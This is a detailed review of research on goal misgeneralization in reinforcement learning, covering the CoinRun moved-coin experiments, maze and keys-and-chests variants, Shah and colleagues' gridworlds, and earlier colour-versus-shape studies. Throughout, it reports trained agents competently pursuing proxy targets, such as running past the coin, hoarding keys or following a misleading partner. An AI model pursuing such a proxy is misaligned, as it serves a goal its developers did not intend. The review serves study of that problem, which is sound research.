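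They also imitated the older Atari style of training, in which an agent plays the same levels in the same order and must complete each one to reach the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the games in general. Larger networks again did better, while the small Atari network almost completely failed to learn.

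### What the generators vary and what they hold fixed

CoinRun's generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the positions of crates, the positions and types of obstacles, and the artwork, but it always places the coin at the far right. Most Procgen generators place objects at random among the valid positions, but several games, like CoinRun, keep the goal in a fixed position.

| Game | Main source of reward | Where the generator puts it |
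|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin | Always at the far right |
| Ninja | Mushroom | Always at the end of the level |
| Leaper | Finish line | Always beyond the last lane of traffic or water |
| Climber | Stars | Random, but the last platform always has one |
| Maze | Cheese | Random |
| Jumper | Carrot | Random, with an on-screen compass pointing to it |

In Maze, a mouse that always ran to the same corner would usually miss the cheese, so ordinary training discourages that habit. A mouse could learn it only if someone changed the level generator, as Langosco and colleagues did by always placing the cheese in one corner. The unmodified CoinRun generator already puts the coin at the right end of every level, so an agent can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

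Adding levels gets rid of accidental patterns but cannot get rid of a pattern that the generator imposes. Suppose that some coincidence, such as a crate lying just before the last jump, holds in a fraction $q$ of all the levels that the generator can produce. The probability that it holds in every one of $n$ training levels is

$$q^n$$

If $q$ is 0.9, the coincidence has about a 35% chance of holding across 10 levels and about a 0.003% chance of holding across 100. A network that relied on it would soon meet levels where it failed, and training could correct that reliance. But the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, so $q$ is 1 and $q^n$ is 1 for any $n$. An agent could train on all 2<sup>32</sup> levels without meeting one where heading for the end and heading for the coin led to different rewards.

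Training on more levels improves the agent's skill at jumping and dodging, which could change how it fails when the coin is moved. An agent trained on 100 levels will often die early, while one trained on 100,000 can reach the far wall but miss the coin. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues had found necessary to close the generalization gap in Procgen, so their agents were well trained by the standards of the overfitting literature.

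The lower constant for CoinRun is the return of an agent trained with its observations masked out. That return was about 5, which means the agent took the coin in roughly half of its attempts. Procgen agents have no memory by default, so a blind one can learn little more than a fixed mixture of moves, presumably one that mostly runs right and jumps. Keshari's random player reached only 3.28, so training taught the blind agent something useful about CoinRun that did not involve recognizing a coin. The comparison is rough, since the constants are rounded and the two experiments may not have used identical settings.

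The blind score does not always show whether the goal is fixed, though. In Maze, where the cheese moves, it is 4 on the hard setting and 5 on the easy one, probably because some mazes are as small as three squares by three, so an agent can stumble on the cheese. In Ninja, where the mushroom is always at the end, it is 2 on the hard setting because reaching the mushroom requires careful jumps.

### Lost skill or a wrong target

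Zhang and colleagues give the clearest description of a failing agent, one trained on only 10 corridor mazes. In those mazes it took nearly the best route and corrected itself when a sticky action pushed it off course. In an unseen maze it collected one nearby object, then spent the rest of its 200 steps in the same corner, often bumping into walls. The agent had lost its skill, and nothing in its behaviour suggests a different goal. The researchers caution that they chose the illustrated mazes as representative examples and that a single run can be good or bad by chance.

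Zhang and colleagues' agents with scrambled rewards still overfitted after training on many mazes. But Zhang and colleagues say that these agents had properly understood how the mazes worked and had merely memorized the wrong values for the objects. This resembles goal misgeneralization, since the agents could still find their way around but went for objects that no longer earned reward. However, collecting bombs really had earned reward in some training mazes, and the agent had no way to tell which objects were valuable in a new maze. The test was designed to make good performance impossible, so it breaks the Principle of Unchanged Optimality, and the agents' failure is evidence about memory capacity. Still, the experiment shows that by 2018 researchers had distinguished between an agent that doesn't understand its environment and one that understands it but has overfitted to the rewards.

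The evidence for several other early failures consists almost entirely of scores. In a blog post about CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues recall that agents trained on the *Sonic* benchmark did very well on their training levels but poorly on the test levels, and that agents in the GVG-AI framework, a set of simple arcade games, did poorly at difficulty settings they had not seen in training. A low score at an unfamiliar difficulty suggests that the agent lost its skill, but the agent could also have been skilfully doing something unrewarded.

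Using the same arcade games, Justesen and colleagues reported in 2018 that an agent's performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had built its training levels. Cobbe and colleagues cited this result in the CoinRun paper, so they knew that an agent could adapt to a generator's patterns as well as to individual levels. CoinRun's placement of the coin is one such pattern. The general idea was therefore published three years before the moved-coin experiments, but as a finding about performance.

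In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is at the end, so an agent that heads for the end instead of the coin scores just as well. Nearly all of the 33-point gap between training and test scores at 100 training levels must therefore come from agents that could not get through new levels. These are capability failures, and Cobbe and colleagues were right to call them overfitting. Their experiment could not have revealed goal misgeneralization, because the coin was at the end of the test levels too.

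Some Procgen games could have revealed a misgeneralized goal. In Plunder, the player has to sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones, and a marker in the corner of the screen shows which colour to attack. An agent that ignored the marker and memorized which types of ship were enemies in its 500 training levels might aim accurately at friendly ships in new levels. This failure would look the same as bad aim in the returns and generalization gaps that Cobbe and colleagues published for Plunder.

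### Later methods and the state of Procgen scores

Many researchers have tried to improve scores on Procgen. In their 2023 paper on exploration, Weltevrede and colleagues sorted the approaches into two main groups. The first varies the training tasks more widely, by altering the images or the simulated physics, in the hope that the test tasks will fall within the range. The second tries to handle the expected differences between training and test directly, through network design or regularization. Many of the methods in both groups build on PPO.

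Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, traced some overfitting to misleading patterns in the agent's own experience. In their example, the agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid, and each of the four training tasks has its own starting position and background colour. An agent that always takes the shortest route sees only one correct direction for each colour, so it can learn to choose its direction by colour. An ordinary PPO agent did badly when the background was a new colour.

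Their remedy begins each episode with a random number of exploration steps that ignore reward. The PPO agent takes over where exploration ends and learns only from what happens afterwards. It then sees every colour paired with every correct direction, so colour no longer predicts which direction is correct. The method improved generalization in the grid and in Procgen.

This is close to the coin problem, because the agent has again learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer. But the agent in the grid can break the pattern by walking to another arm of the cross, whereas exploring does not move the coin in CoinRun. Weltevrede and colleagues treat their tests as in-distribution and do not claim to solve the problem that arises when the source of the levels changes.

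Published Procgen scores were hard to rank in 2026 because most of the projects in Keshari's audit never explicitly set how the agent should choose actions during testing. Keshari's own briefly trained CoinRun agents had a test return of only 0.14 on Procgen's normalized scale, barely above that of an agent given no visual input.

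## The moved-coin experiments that defined goal misgeneralization

In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, so Procgen scores could not be used to tell whether an agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Since 2019, AI safety researchers worried about advanced AI systems had wanted an experiment that could settle this kind of question. They had described two in some detail before anyone ran one, and neither involved CoinRun.

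### Proposals from 2019

"Inner alignment" is the AI safety term for the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective that its training rewarded. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) listed tests of it that researchers could run immediately. One was to train an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives call for different behaviour. The experimenter would look for cases where the agent competently pursues a proxy but earns little of the true reward.

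In September 2019 Evan Hubinger posted a fuller plan on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He imagined training an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marked the end, and then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow placed elsewhere. The agent might get lost or still find the end, but Hubinger was interested in a third outcome, in which it skilfully navigated to the arrow. He worried that the result would look trivial if researchers had deliberately designed the environment so that two goals coincided in training, so he wanted an environment natural enough to show that the problem was not an artefact of the design.

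Matthew Barnett replied within days with a game of keys and chests, modelled on the human diet. Craving calories helped our ancestors when food was scarce, and people still crave them now that food is plentiful. An agent trained where keys were scarce might likewise keep hoarding them where they were plentiful. Barnett suggested checking this by comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, each as efficiently as possible.

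Hubinger thought an agent's skill could generalize without its goal only if the agent searched internally through possible plans. Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the DeepMind paper on goal misgeneralization, disagreed. He argued that learned rules of thumb could also carry over to new environments, and that an observer could still infer a goal from the behaviour. The later experiments used ordinary networks with no built-in search component, and Langosco and colleagues do not claim that these networks searched internally.

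The team that ran the experiments formed in 2021 through AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for research projects. Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and thought of moving the coin. jbkjr and Langosco hoped the results would convince machine learning researchers, especially those studying out-of-distribution robustness, that the problem existed, though it might "already seem obvious" to safety researchers.

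### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four environments. They report that the behaviour in each environment was consistent across several training runs that differed only in random seed.

| Environment | Training levels | Change at test | What the agent did | Behavioural objective inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random reachable place | Generally ignored the coin and went to the end | Move right |
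| Maze, fixed cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner | Reach that corner |
| Maze, colour or shape | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line, both in random places | Chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102) | Reach the yellow object |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest | Collect as many keys as possible |

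"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counts two kinds of failure in CoinRun and measures them on different levels. It counts goal misgeneralization on levels with a randomly placed coin, when the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. It counts capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end, when the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that froze when the coin was misplaced would therefore appear in neither count. Still, an agent can't reach the end without clearing the obstacles, so each case counted as goal misgeneralization is evidence that the agent kept its skill.

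An agent that ignored coins would still collect some of them, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin and went on to the end less often than this baseline predicted, even when it had never seen a moved coin in training. This suggests that it collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it, so seeing the coin had some influence on its moves.

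Researchers have since disagreed about whether this influence is real. In their version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible, and concluded that their agent collected coins only by accident. Unlike the agents of Langosco and colleagues, theirs were trained with V-MPO and had a memory. They averaged their results over ten training runs and 1,000 episodes.

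*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, followed the original training recipe and found that its agent took the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that could not see the screen, and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, took it in 55.50%. The blind program is also a worse player, so the agent's extra 3.6 points could come from surviving longer. Making the coin invisible is a more informative test because it leaves the agent's skill unchanged. The paper also shows its agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. An improved agent turned back for the coin in that situation, but still collected only 65.42% of coins overall. On these levels, an agent that ignores the coin can therefore score within about ten points of one that will go back for it.

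In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a PPO agent in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved the agent's performance, but methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after it had already made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case these methods would not detect a moved coin as unfamiliar.

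This is hard to reconcile with the above-baseline result, unless training runs or versions of the game differ in how much a network learns about coins. But none of these studies found more than a weak tendency to go for the coin in an agent trained on ordinary levels. Even the agent that took the coin in 59.13% of levels did little better than a program that could not see it.

### Cheese, lines and gems

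Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse in Procgen's Maze on levels where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it on ordinary levels, where the cheese can be anywhere. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The mazes normally have only one route between any two squares, so simply pressing up and right would soon lead to a dead end. The agent had to find a route, which makes its skill easier to see here than in CoinRun.

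In their 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco grouped the maze result with the CoinRun result. They thought both agents had learned something simple about which buttons to press, such as "move right", instead of how to recognize the object that gave the reward. A commenter, adamShimi, objected that finding the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. The published paper distinguishes a directional proxy, such as moving right, from a location proxy, such as the corner.

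Hubinger's plan had the roles of object and location reversed. His agent was supposed to reach the end of the maze but might go to the arrow instead, whereas the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese but went to a particular location. A reader of Hubinger's post was unsure whether the agent was meant to find the arrow or the exit.

The colour-or-shape maze removes location as a clue. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Apart from occasions when it got stuck in a corner, the agent usually went to the gem. The figure of 89% leaves out mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line, since touching the line there would not show a preference. (The 2021 post describes an earlier version of the experiment with different objects.)

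Langosco and colleagues say only that choosing the gem would be goal misgeneralization if they had meant the agent to collect lines and not gems. Nothing in training indicates whether colour or shape matters, so the experiment is better evidence about inductive bias than about an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the preference is less general than it looks. A digital image stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line by its green component would later choose a yellow gem over a red line, which has no green in it. An agent that relied on the red component would respond to both. The study also gave trained agents a choice between a green line and a red line, and their choices correlated clearly with their choices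 between the yellow gem and the red line. It concluded that an agent that seems to prefer shape has merely settled on a different colour channel for detecting its goal, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. The 102 trials behind the 89% figure measure how reliably an agent chose between the objects, but not how often a newly trained agent would learn the same preference.

### Keys and Chests

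Langosco and colleagues built Barnett's game by adapting Heist, another Procgen game. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches, which earns no reward by itself. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears, and the agent receives its reward.

When keys are scarce and chests are common, every key is worth collecting because there is always another chest to open. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed the final reward and so lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, which show what it is carrying, and kept trying for the rest of the episode while chests remained closed.

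Unlike the other proxies, collecting keys is imperfect even during training, because an agent that only collected keys would earn no reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it collects keys more often than it opens chests, which gives it more successes to learn from.

This is the least clear-cut of the four results. The agent still opened chests, and adamShimi's proposed description of its goal, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", would account for much of the same behaviour. The agent's average return was much lower with many keys than with many chests, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The number of chests an agent can open is limited by the number of keys or chests, whichever is smaller, so the returns are comparable only if that limit is similar in both environments. Barnett's two hand-written programs would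 have given a firmer standard of comparison, but Langosco and colleagues relied on describing what the agent did. The strongest evidence is the episodes in which it chased the pictures of keys, since no efficient plan for opening chests would include that.

### Moving right or going to the wall

The moved-coin experiment showed that the CoinRun agent did not pursue the coin, but it did not show what the agent pursued instead. In training, the coin always lay beside a tall wall at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent might have learned either to move right or to go to the wall.

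Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by letting the agent walk through the end wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or come back after passing through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. If it had even a 3% chance of stopping each time, 114 cases without a stop would be unlikely.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. They took 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and averaged the critic's predictions for each group. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the prediction peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to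 the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the agent kept moving.

The actor and critic could learn different aims because the actor does not use the critic when it chooses a move. During training, the critic had to predict how soon a reward would arrive, and the wall was a reliable sign that one was near. The actor only had to choose moves that led to the wall, which for most of a level meant going right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's aim a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because moving right stands in for the wall, which stands in for the coin. They warn that the actor could therefore learn the wrong aim even if the critic had learned to predict reward correctly.

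They also tried to find which parts of the picture the critic was responding to by calculating how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colouring the picture accordingly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat this as weak evidence, partly because the direction of the effect was often hard to interpret. For example, a dangerous buzzsaw sometimes appeared to raise the critic's prediction. The maps suggested that the wall mattered more than the coin, but didn't show whether the coin had some influence.

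The wall test can't distinguish an agent that aims to go right from one that presses right out of habit in any unfamiliar scene, because the area beyond the wall was new to the agent. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might fit the behaviour, but argue that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes.

### An earlier agent that seemed to value the coin

A year before the moved-coin experiments, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network on the original CoinRun for about two billion steps, after which it failed only about one level in 200. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), they tried to find out which objects in the picture raised or lowered the critic's prediction.

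Their method works on a hidden layer partway through the network. Write $A(x)$ for the activity of that layer when the network receives the picture $x$, and $F$ for the calculation that turns this activity into the critic's prediction. The method assigns each unit in the layer a share of the prediction:

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The method raises the layer's activity gradually from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each unit contributes to the change in the prediction ($\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers unit by unit). These contributions add up to the prediction minus the value of $F$ when the layer has no activity. The researchers then grouped units that tended to work together into a few "features" and checked what each feature responded to. One responded to coins, others to buzzsaws and enemies. The coin feature usually raised the prediction.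 Once, the prediction jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the scenery beside a wall for a coin.

jbkjr and Langosco downloaded the published network and ran it on levels with moved coins, where it behaved just like their own agent. Unless it ran into the coin by accident, it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, though a reader could easily conclude from the published results that it had learned to pursue the coin. An agent with a misgeneralized goal had therefore been published in 2020, in an article by a co-author of the Procgen paper, without anyone remarking on its goal.

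Hilton and colleagues came close to the moved-coin finding in several places. They noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which could explain why some objects had effects in the opposite direction to what they expected. If the prediction should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. They had identified the link that the moved-coin experiments later broke, but they used it only to explain their measurements and did not ask where the agent would go if the coin and the wall were separated. They also noticed that the coin feature responded strongly when the agent was moving right at full speed, which the original game displays as a white square in the corner of the picture. And they remarked that an agent can solve CoinRun with simple visual shortcuts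 that work on the narrow range of training images and behave unpredictably elsewhere.

The researchers already had a method for testing whether the agent needed to see the coin. To confirm that one feature detected buzzsaws, they altered the network to remove it, and deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels. For comparison, they made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, and the unaltered agent died from them in 32.20% of levels. They did not report hiding the coins in the same way. In ordinary levels, an agent that runs to the end would presumably still have reached an invisible coin, which would have been a strong hint that it did not need to see the coin.

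jbkjr and Langosco then applied the article's tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer raised the prediction. Where the original analysis had found one clear coin feature, theirs found several features that responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer picture by following the critic's prediction through a whole episode, which showed a far stronger rise as the agent approached the right-hand wall than at the coin.

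Jacob Hilton's reply under their post accepted what they said about the agent's behaviour but gave several reasons for caution about what they said about its network:

- The original CoinRun and the Procgen version differ slightly. Hilton's network had learned on the original, which shows the agent's speed in the corner, while the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which does not. The test was therefore more unfamiliar to the network than they had realized.
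- They had used levels with moved coins both to pick out the important features and to measure their effects. If they had picked the features on ordinary levels instead, the coin feature might still have shown some effect, only too weak for their procedure to select it.
- If the coin feature does matter less on the new levels, there could be two causes. The early layers might respond less to the coin, or the later layers might give the response less weight. Hilton guessed that it was a mixture of both.
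- The method illustrates a feature with the pictures that excite it most, so coins may dominate those pictures even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

None of these points affects the finding that the agent runs past the coin. If anything, the difference between the versions strengthens that finding, because the published network kept its skill even though the speed display was missing. The difference does weaken the comparison of coin features, because the feature that responded to coins also responded to the speed display.

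### Shields, trees and a misleading partner

In the examples so far, researchers deliberately made a proxy coincide with the intended objective. Shah and colleagues built two small games in which the difference between training and test arises in other ways, and described a third case that they had not designed.

In the first game, Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it carries a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always still around, and another trained on 200-step episodes. In 200-step tests, the agents trained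 on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the others, even after destroying the monsters.

This is a stronger case than CoinRun in one respect, because the short episodes contained the information needed to learn the right goal. The agent ate some apples and received points for them, and it never received points for picking up a shield. But the effect was partial, and Shah and colleagues place the agent's goal somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present.

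Tree Gridworld has no separate test. An agent earns a point for each tree it cuts down, and trees grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left. When $n$ trees remain out of a maximum of 10, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance of regrowth is about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent can barely cut anything, so any improvement at cutting earns more reward through a long stretch of training. Once it is good at cutting, it cuts down every tree in most copies of the game and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the forest never recovered.

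They read the first collapse as goal misgeneralization, since the agent's experience until then was consistent with both "cut trees as fast as possible" and "cut trees sustainably". But the collapse can be read more simply as part of ordinary learning. The agent had not yet experienced a tree shortage that it had caused, and it changed its behaviour after enough experience of one.

In the third case, an agent visited coloured spheres in the wrong order because it followed a bot. A team including Bhoopchand and Hughes built the agent in 2022 to study cultural transmission, in which an agent picks up a skill by watching others. Hughes pointed out the case to Shah and colleagues, who call it an example found "in the wild". This makes it better evidence than the other cases that the problem can arise without anyone trying to produce it.

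Following the partner was a good strategy in training, because the partner was never wrong and the agent lost points by trying orders at random. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent also learned to remember the route and complete it alone. The agent received no reward for following itself, but it was also trained to predict the partner's position relative to its own, which encouraged it to keep track of the partner.

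During testing, the researchers kept the partner present throughout and varied its behaviour. They ran each pairing in 100 worlds, each containing five spheres and obstacles. The agent kept following even the bot that always chose an incorrect next sphere. In training, following its partner had never led to a string of penalties, so the agent had no chance to learn to stop following when penalised.

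This example has one advantage over the moved coin as a demonstration: unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent had both a memory and a running record of its losses. It also shows how researchers outside AI safety described the same behaviour. The team that built the agent had already noticed that it would follow a misleading partner, and proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to choose whom to copy.

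## Earlier agents trained on ambiguous targets

In the moved-coin experiments, two descriptions fitted the training target equally well, and the test levels showed which one the agent had learned to follow. Psychologists had used this design on children and rats for decades. A few researchers also tried it on artificial agents before May 2021, and others came close but did not run the decisive test.

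### A word that could name a colour or a shape

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to follow one-word instructions in a small three-dimensional room. The agent started at one end of the room, with two rotating objects at the other, and received a word such as "pencil" or "blue" throughout the episode. It saw the room as an 84 by 84 pixel colour image and typically took about 60 small movements to reach an object. It gained 10 points for bumping into the right object, lost 10 for bumping into the wrong one, and scored 0 if it ran out of time. Successfully trained agents walked straight up to the objects and reliably chose the right one.

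Hill and colleagues then asked how such an agent would interpret an ambiguous word. In 1988 Landau and colleagues had found that infants tend to assume a new word refers to an object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent. During training, the word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and nothing else the agent saw was black or a pencil. The agent could earn full reward by treating "dax" as a word for black things, for pencils, or only for black pencils. In the test, it received the word "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. It had never seen anything blue or any fork in training, so neither object was more familiar.

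They gave the agent 10 points for the pencil and −10 for the fork, and averaged the score over 1,000 test episodes in which the network did not learn. If the agent always reaches one of the objects and chooses the pencil in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the average is

$$10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10$$

A score below zero means that the agent tends to choose by colour. A score well below zero shows that the agent can still find the objects and consistently prefers one kind, because an agent that had lost its skill and was hitting objects at random would score about zero. The average return on moved-coin levels cannot show this. A score near zero is ambiguous, since an agent evenly split between colour and shape would also score zero.

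The agent's preference depended on which other words it had learned:

| Other words in training | How the agent extended "dax" |
|---|---|
| 8 colour words, no shape words | Strongly by colour |
| 8 colour words and 8 shape words | By colour |
| 20 shape words, no colour words | Notably by shape |

Hill and colleagues were most interested in the balanced vocabulary, because nothing in it favoured colour. They suggested that colour is easier to learn because the agent gets it directly from the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Consistent with this, when they modified the network to show which visual layers it used for each word, colour words relied on the lower layers and shape words relied comparatively more on the higher ones.

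On the first of the three questions for earlier studies, the agents kept their skill but went for an object with only one of the two features that had been paired with reward. On the second, Hill and colleagues identified the mechanism, because they had deliberately paired the features and traced the agent's choice to its inputs and its other training. On the third, they called the result a "colour bias" and did not treat it as a failure or look for a remedy. They suggested that such biases might help an agent learn words faster by leaving fewer possible meanings for each new word.

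They trained 16 copies of each agent with different settings and reported the best five. Their results therefore show the preferences of agents that learned the task well, and are weaker evidence of how often an arbitrary training run would produce the same preference.

### Colour in one maze, shape in another

Langosco and colleagues' 2022 colour-or-shape maze has the same design as Hill and colleagues' experiment, with a yellow gem and a red line in place of the fork and the pencil. It produced the same preference for colour. The maze is better evidence of skill, since the agent had to find a route, while Hill and colleagues' agent only had to cross a room. However, Hill and colleagues also varied the rest of the training and showed that this could reverse the preference, while Langosco and colleagues tested only one training set-up.

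Later research supports Hill and colleagues' suspicion that the raw colour values matter. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reproduced the 2022 result in smaller mazes, fixed at five squares by five and without dead ends, and then traced the agents' choices to individual colour channels.

Other experiments have found a preference for shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the psychologists' test to image-recognition networks, which label pictures rather than act, and found a shape bias. Hill and colleagues thought the training data was a more likely cause than the type of network, because the study used ImageNet, a photograph collection with many more categories defined by shape than by colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained maze agents on goals drawn from twelve objects,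 which combined three colours with four shapes. It found that shape tended to influence the agents' later choices more than colour did, and that the preference depended on the object they had trained on. A colour preference in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to agents' preferences in another.

### Grey keys and stiff doors

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, also changed the colour of an object that their agent needed. In their grid world, a simulated robot has to pick up a key, open a door with it and reach a green square. Reaching the square after $t$ steps earns

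$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{t}{250}$$

and failing to reach it within 250 steps earns nothing. They trained agents on 48 small levels, half with red keys and half with green ones, then tested them on 50 levels with grey keys. The simulator represents each colour as a whole number, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so grey was the colour furthest from the training colours.

Agents trained with PPO, the method also used for the CoinRun agents, averaged 0.94 with red or green keys and 0.80 with grey ones. An average of 0.94 corresponds to reaching the square in about 17 steps. The 0.80 could mean that the agents always reached the square but took about 56 steps on average, or that they were as quick as before in about 85% of the levels and failed in the rest. Since no episode can earn more than 1, they must have reached the square in at least 80% of the levels with grey keys.

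This was an ordinary loss of performance. The green square was the only source of reward in every level, so the target was never ambiguous. The colour belonged to the key, which the agent needed to reach the square. An agent that did not recognize a grey key as a key would have been unable to open the door, a capability failure. Sonar and colleagues could have tested whether the agent followed colour or shape by placing a grey key beside a red object that wasn't a key. Going for the red object would have shown that the agent had learned to seek red things.

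Their explanation of the drop is closer to goal misgeneralization than their result is. They argued that standard training can pick up features that "spuriously correlate with good actions", such as the colour of the key. Their remedy trains separate policies for the red-key and green-key levels and averages them to choose moves. Each policy in turn learns to improve the average's performance on its own group of levels. The aim is a combined policy that is optimal for every group, which should rule out habits that work with only one colour. This method averaged 0.85 with grey keys and varied much less between training runs than PPO did.

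The remedy works only if the misleading feature differs between groups of levels. Red and green keys are enough to show that colour doesn't matter. In CoinRun the coin is at the end of every level, so grouping the levels would not help, because heading for the end works equally well in every group.

In another experiment, a simulated robot learned to open doors with a hook. The hinges had little or no friction in training, so hooking the handle and using the outside of the hook worked equally well. PPO learned to use the outside of the hook in three of five runs, to hook the handle in one, and to mix the two in the other. Sonar and colleagues' method learned to hook the handle in all five. Sonar and colleagues then made the hinges much stiffer. From the lowest to the highest test friction, PPO's success rate fell from 96.6% to 78.2%, and their own method's fell from 99.0% to 81.0%. The difference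 of about three points at the highest friction is small compared with the variation between runs, which was more than 12 points for both methods.

Here training allowed more than one technique, and the test showed that one was less robust. But a robot that pushes at a stiff door with the wrong side of its hook is still trying to open the door. It has kept its target and lost some of its skill, which is the reverse of what happened with the CoinRun agent.

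### Returning to a remembered place

An agent that always finds its goal in the same place might learn to go to that place rather than to the goal, as the mouse did in Langosco and colleagues' maze after training with the cheese always in one corner. Navigation researchers had already trained agents on goals in fixed positions for years. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect of fixing or varying the goal's position, so its experiments are a good place to look for this behaviour.

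Their agent explored mazes in first-person view and had a memory. Each episode lasted 1,200 steps. The agent earned 10 points whenever it reached the goal, then restarted in the same maze with the goal still in the same place. It could also collect apples worth 1 point each. The best strategy was therefore to find the goal once, remember where it was and keep returning. To measure this, Dhiman and colleagues compared the time the agent took to find the goal first with the average time it took to find it again:

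$$\text{Latency} = \frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N - \tau_1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the agent reached the goal, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_N$ are the steps at which it first and last did so. An agent that reached the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 would score 3, because it took 300 steps the first time and an average of 100 each time afterwards. A score near 1 means that finding the goal once did not help the agent reach it faster again. They also compared the distance the agent travelled with the approximate length of the shortest route.

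Dhiman and colleagues could fix or randomize the agent's starting point, the goal's position and the maze's layout. When the maze and goal stayed the same throughout training and testing, the agent took close to the shortest route. When the maze stayed the same but the goal moved between episodes, the agent generally returned to the goal faster than it had first found it, though not by the shortest route. In unseen mazes, it reached the goal no faster on later visits than on the first, even after training on 1,000 other mazes.

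Dhiman and colleagues examined this failure more closely in two simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. The agent took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other, which was no better than chance. In the first maze, it set off in whatever direction it was facing. They suspected that it had learned a general way of exploring, since its reward rose when they increased the number of training mazes from 10 to 100 but hardly changed after that.

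The agent failed to use what it had seen of a new maze. It showed no preference for a place where the goal used to be, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a different target. Dhiman and colleagues accurately described the problem as a failure to transfer the ability to use map information.

The agent trained with a fixed goal might have behaved differently. Dhiman and colleagues noted that it learned the goal's location during training, but they kept the goal there during testing. They moved the goal between test episodes only for agents that had trained with a moving goal. They could have found out whether an agent would return to the old location by training it on a fixed goal and then moving the goal. Their experimental suite could already do both, but they did not need this combination to learn whether agents used maps.

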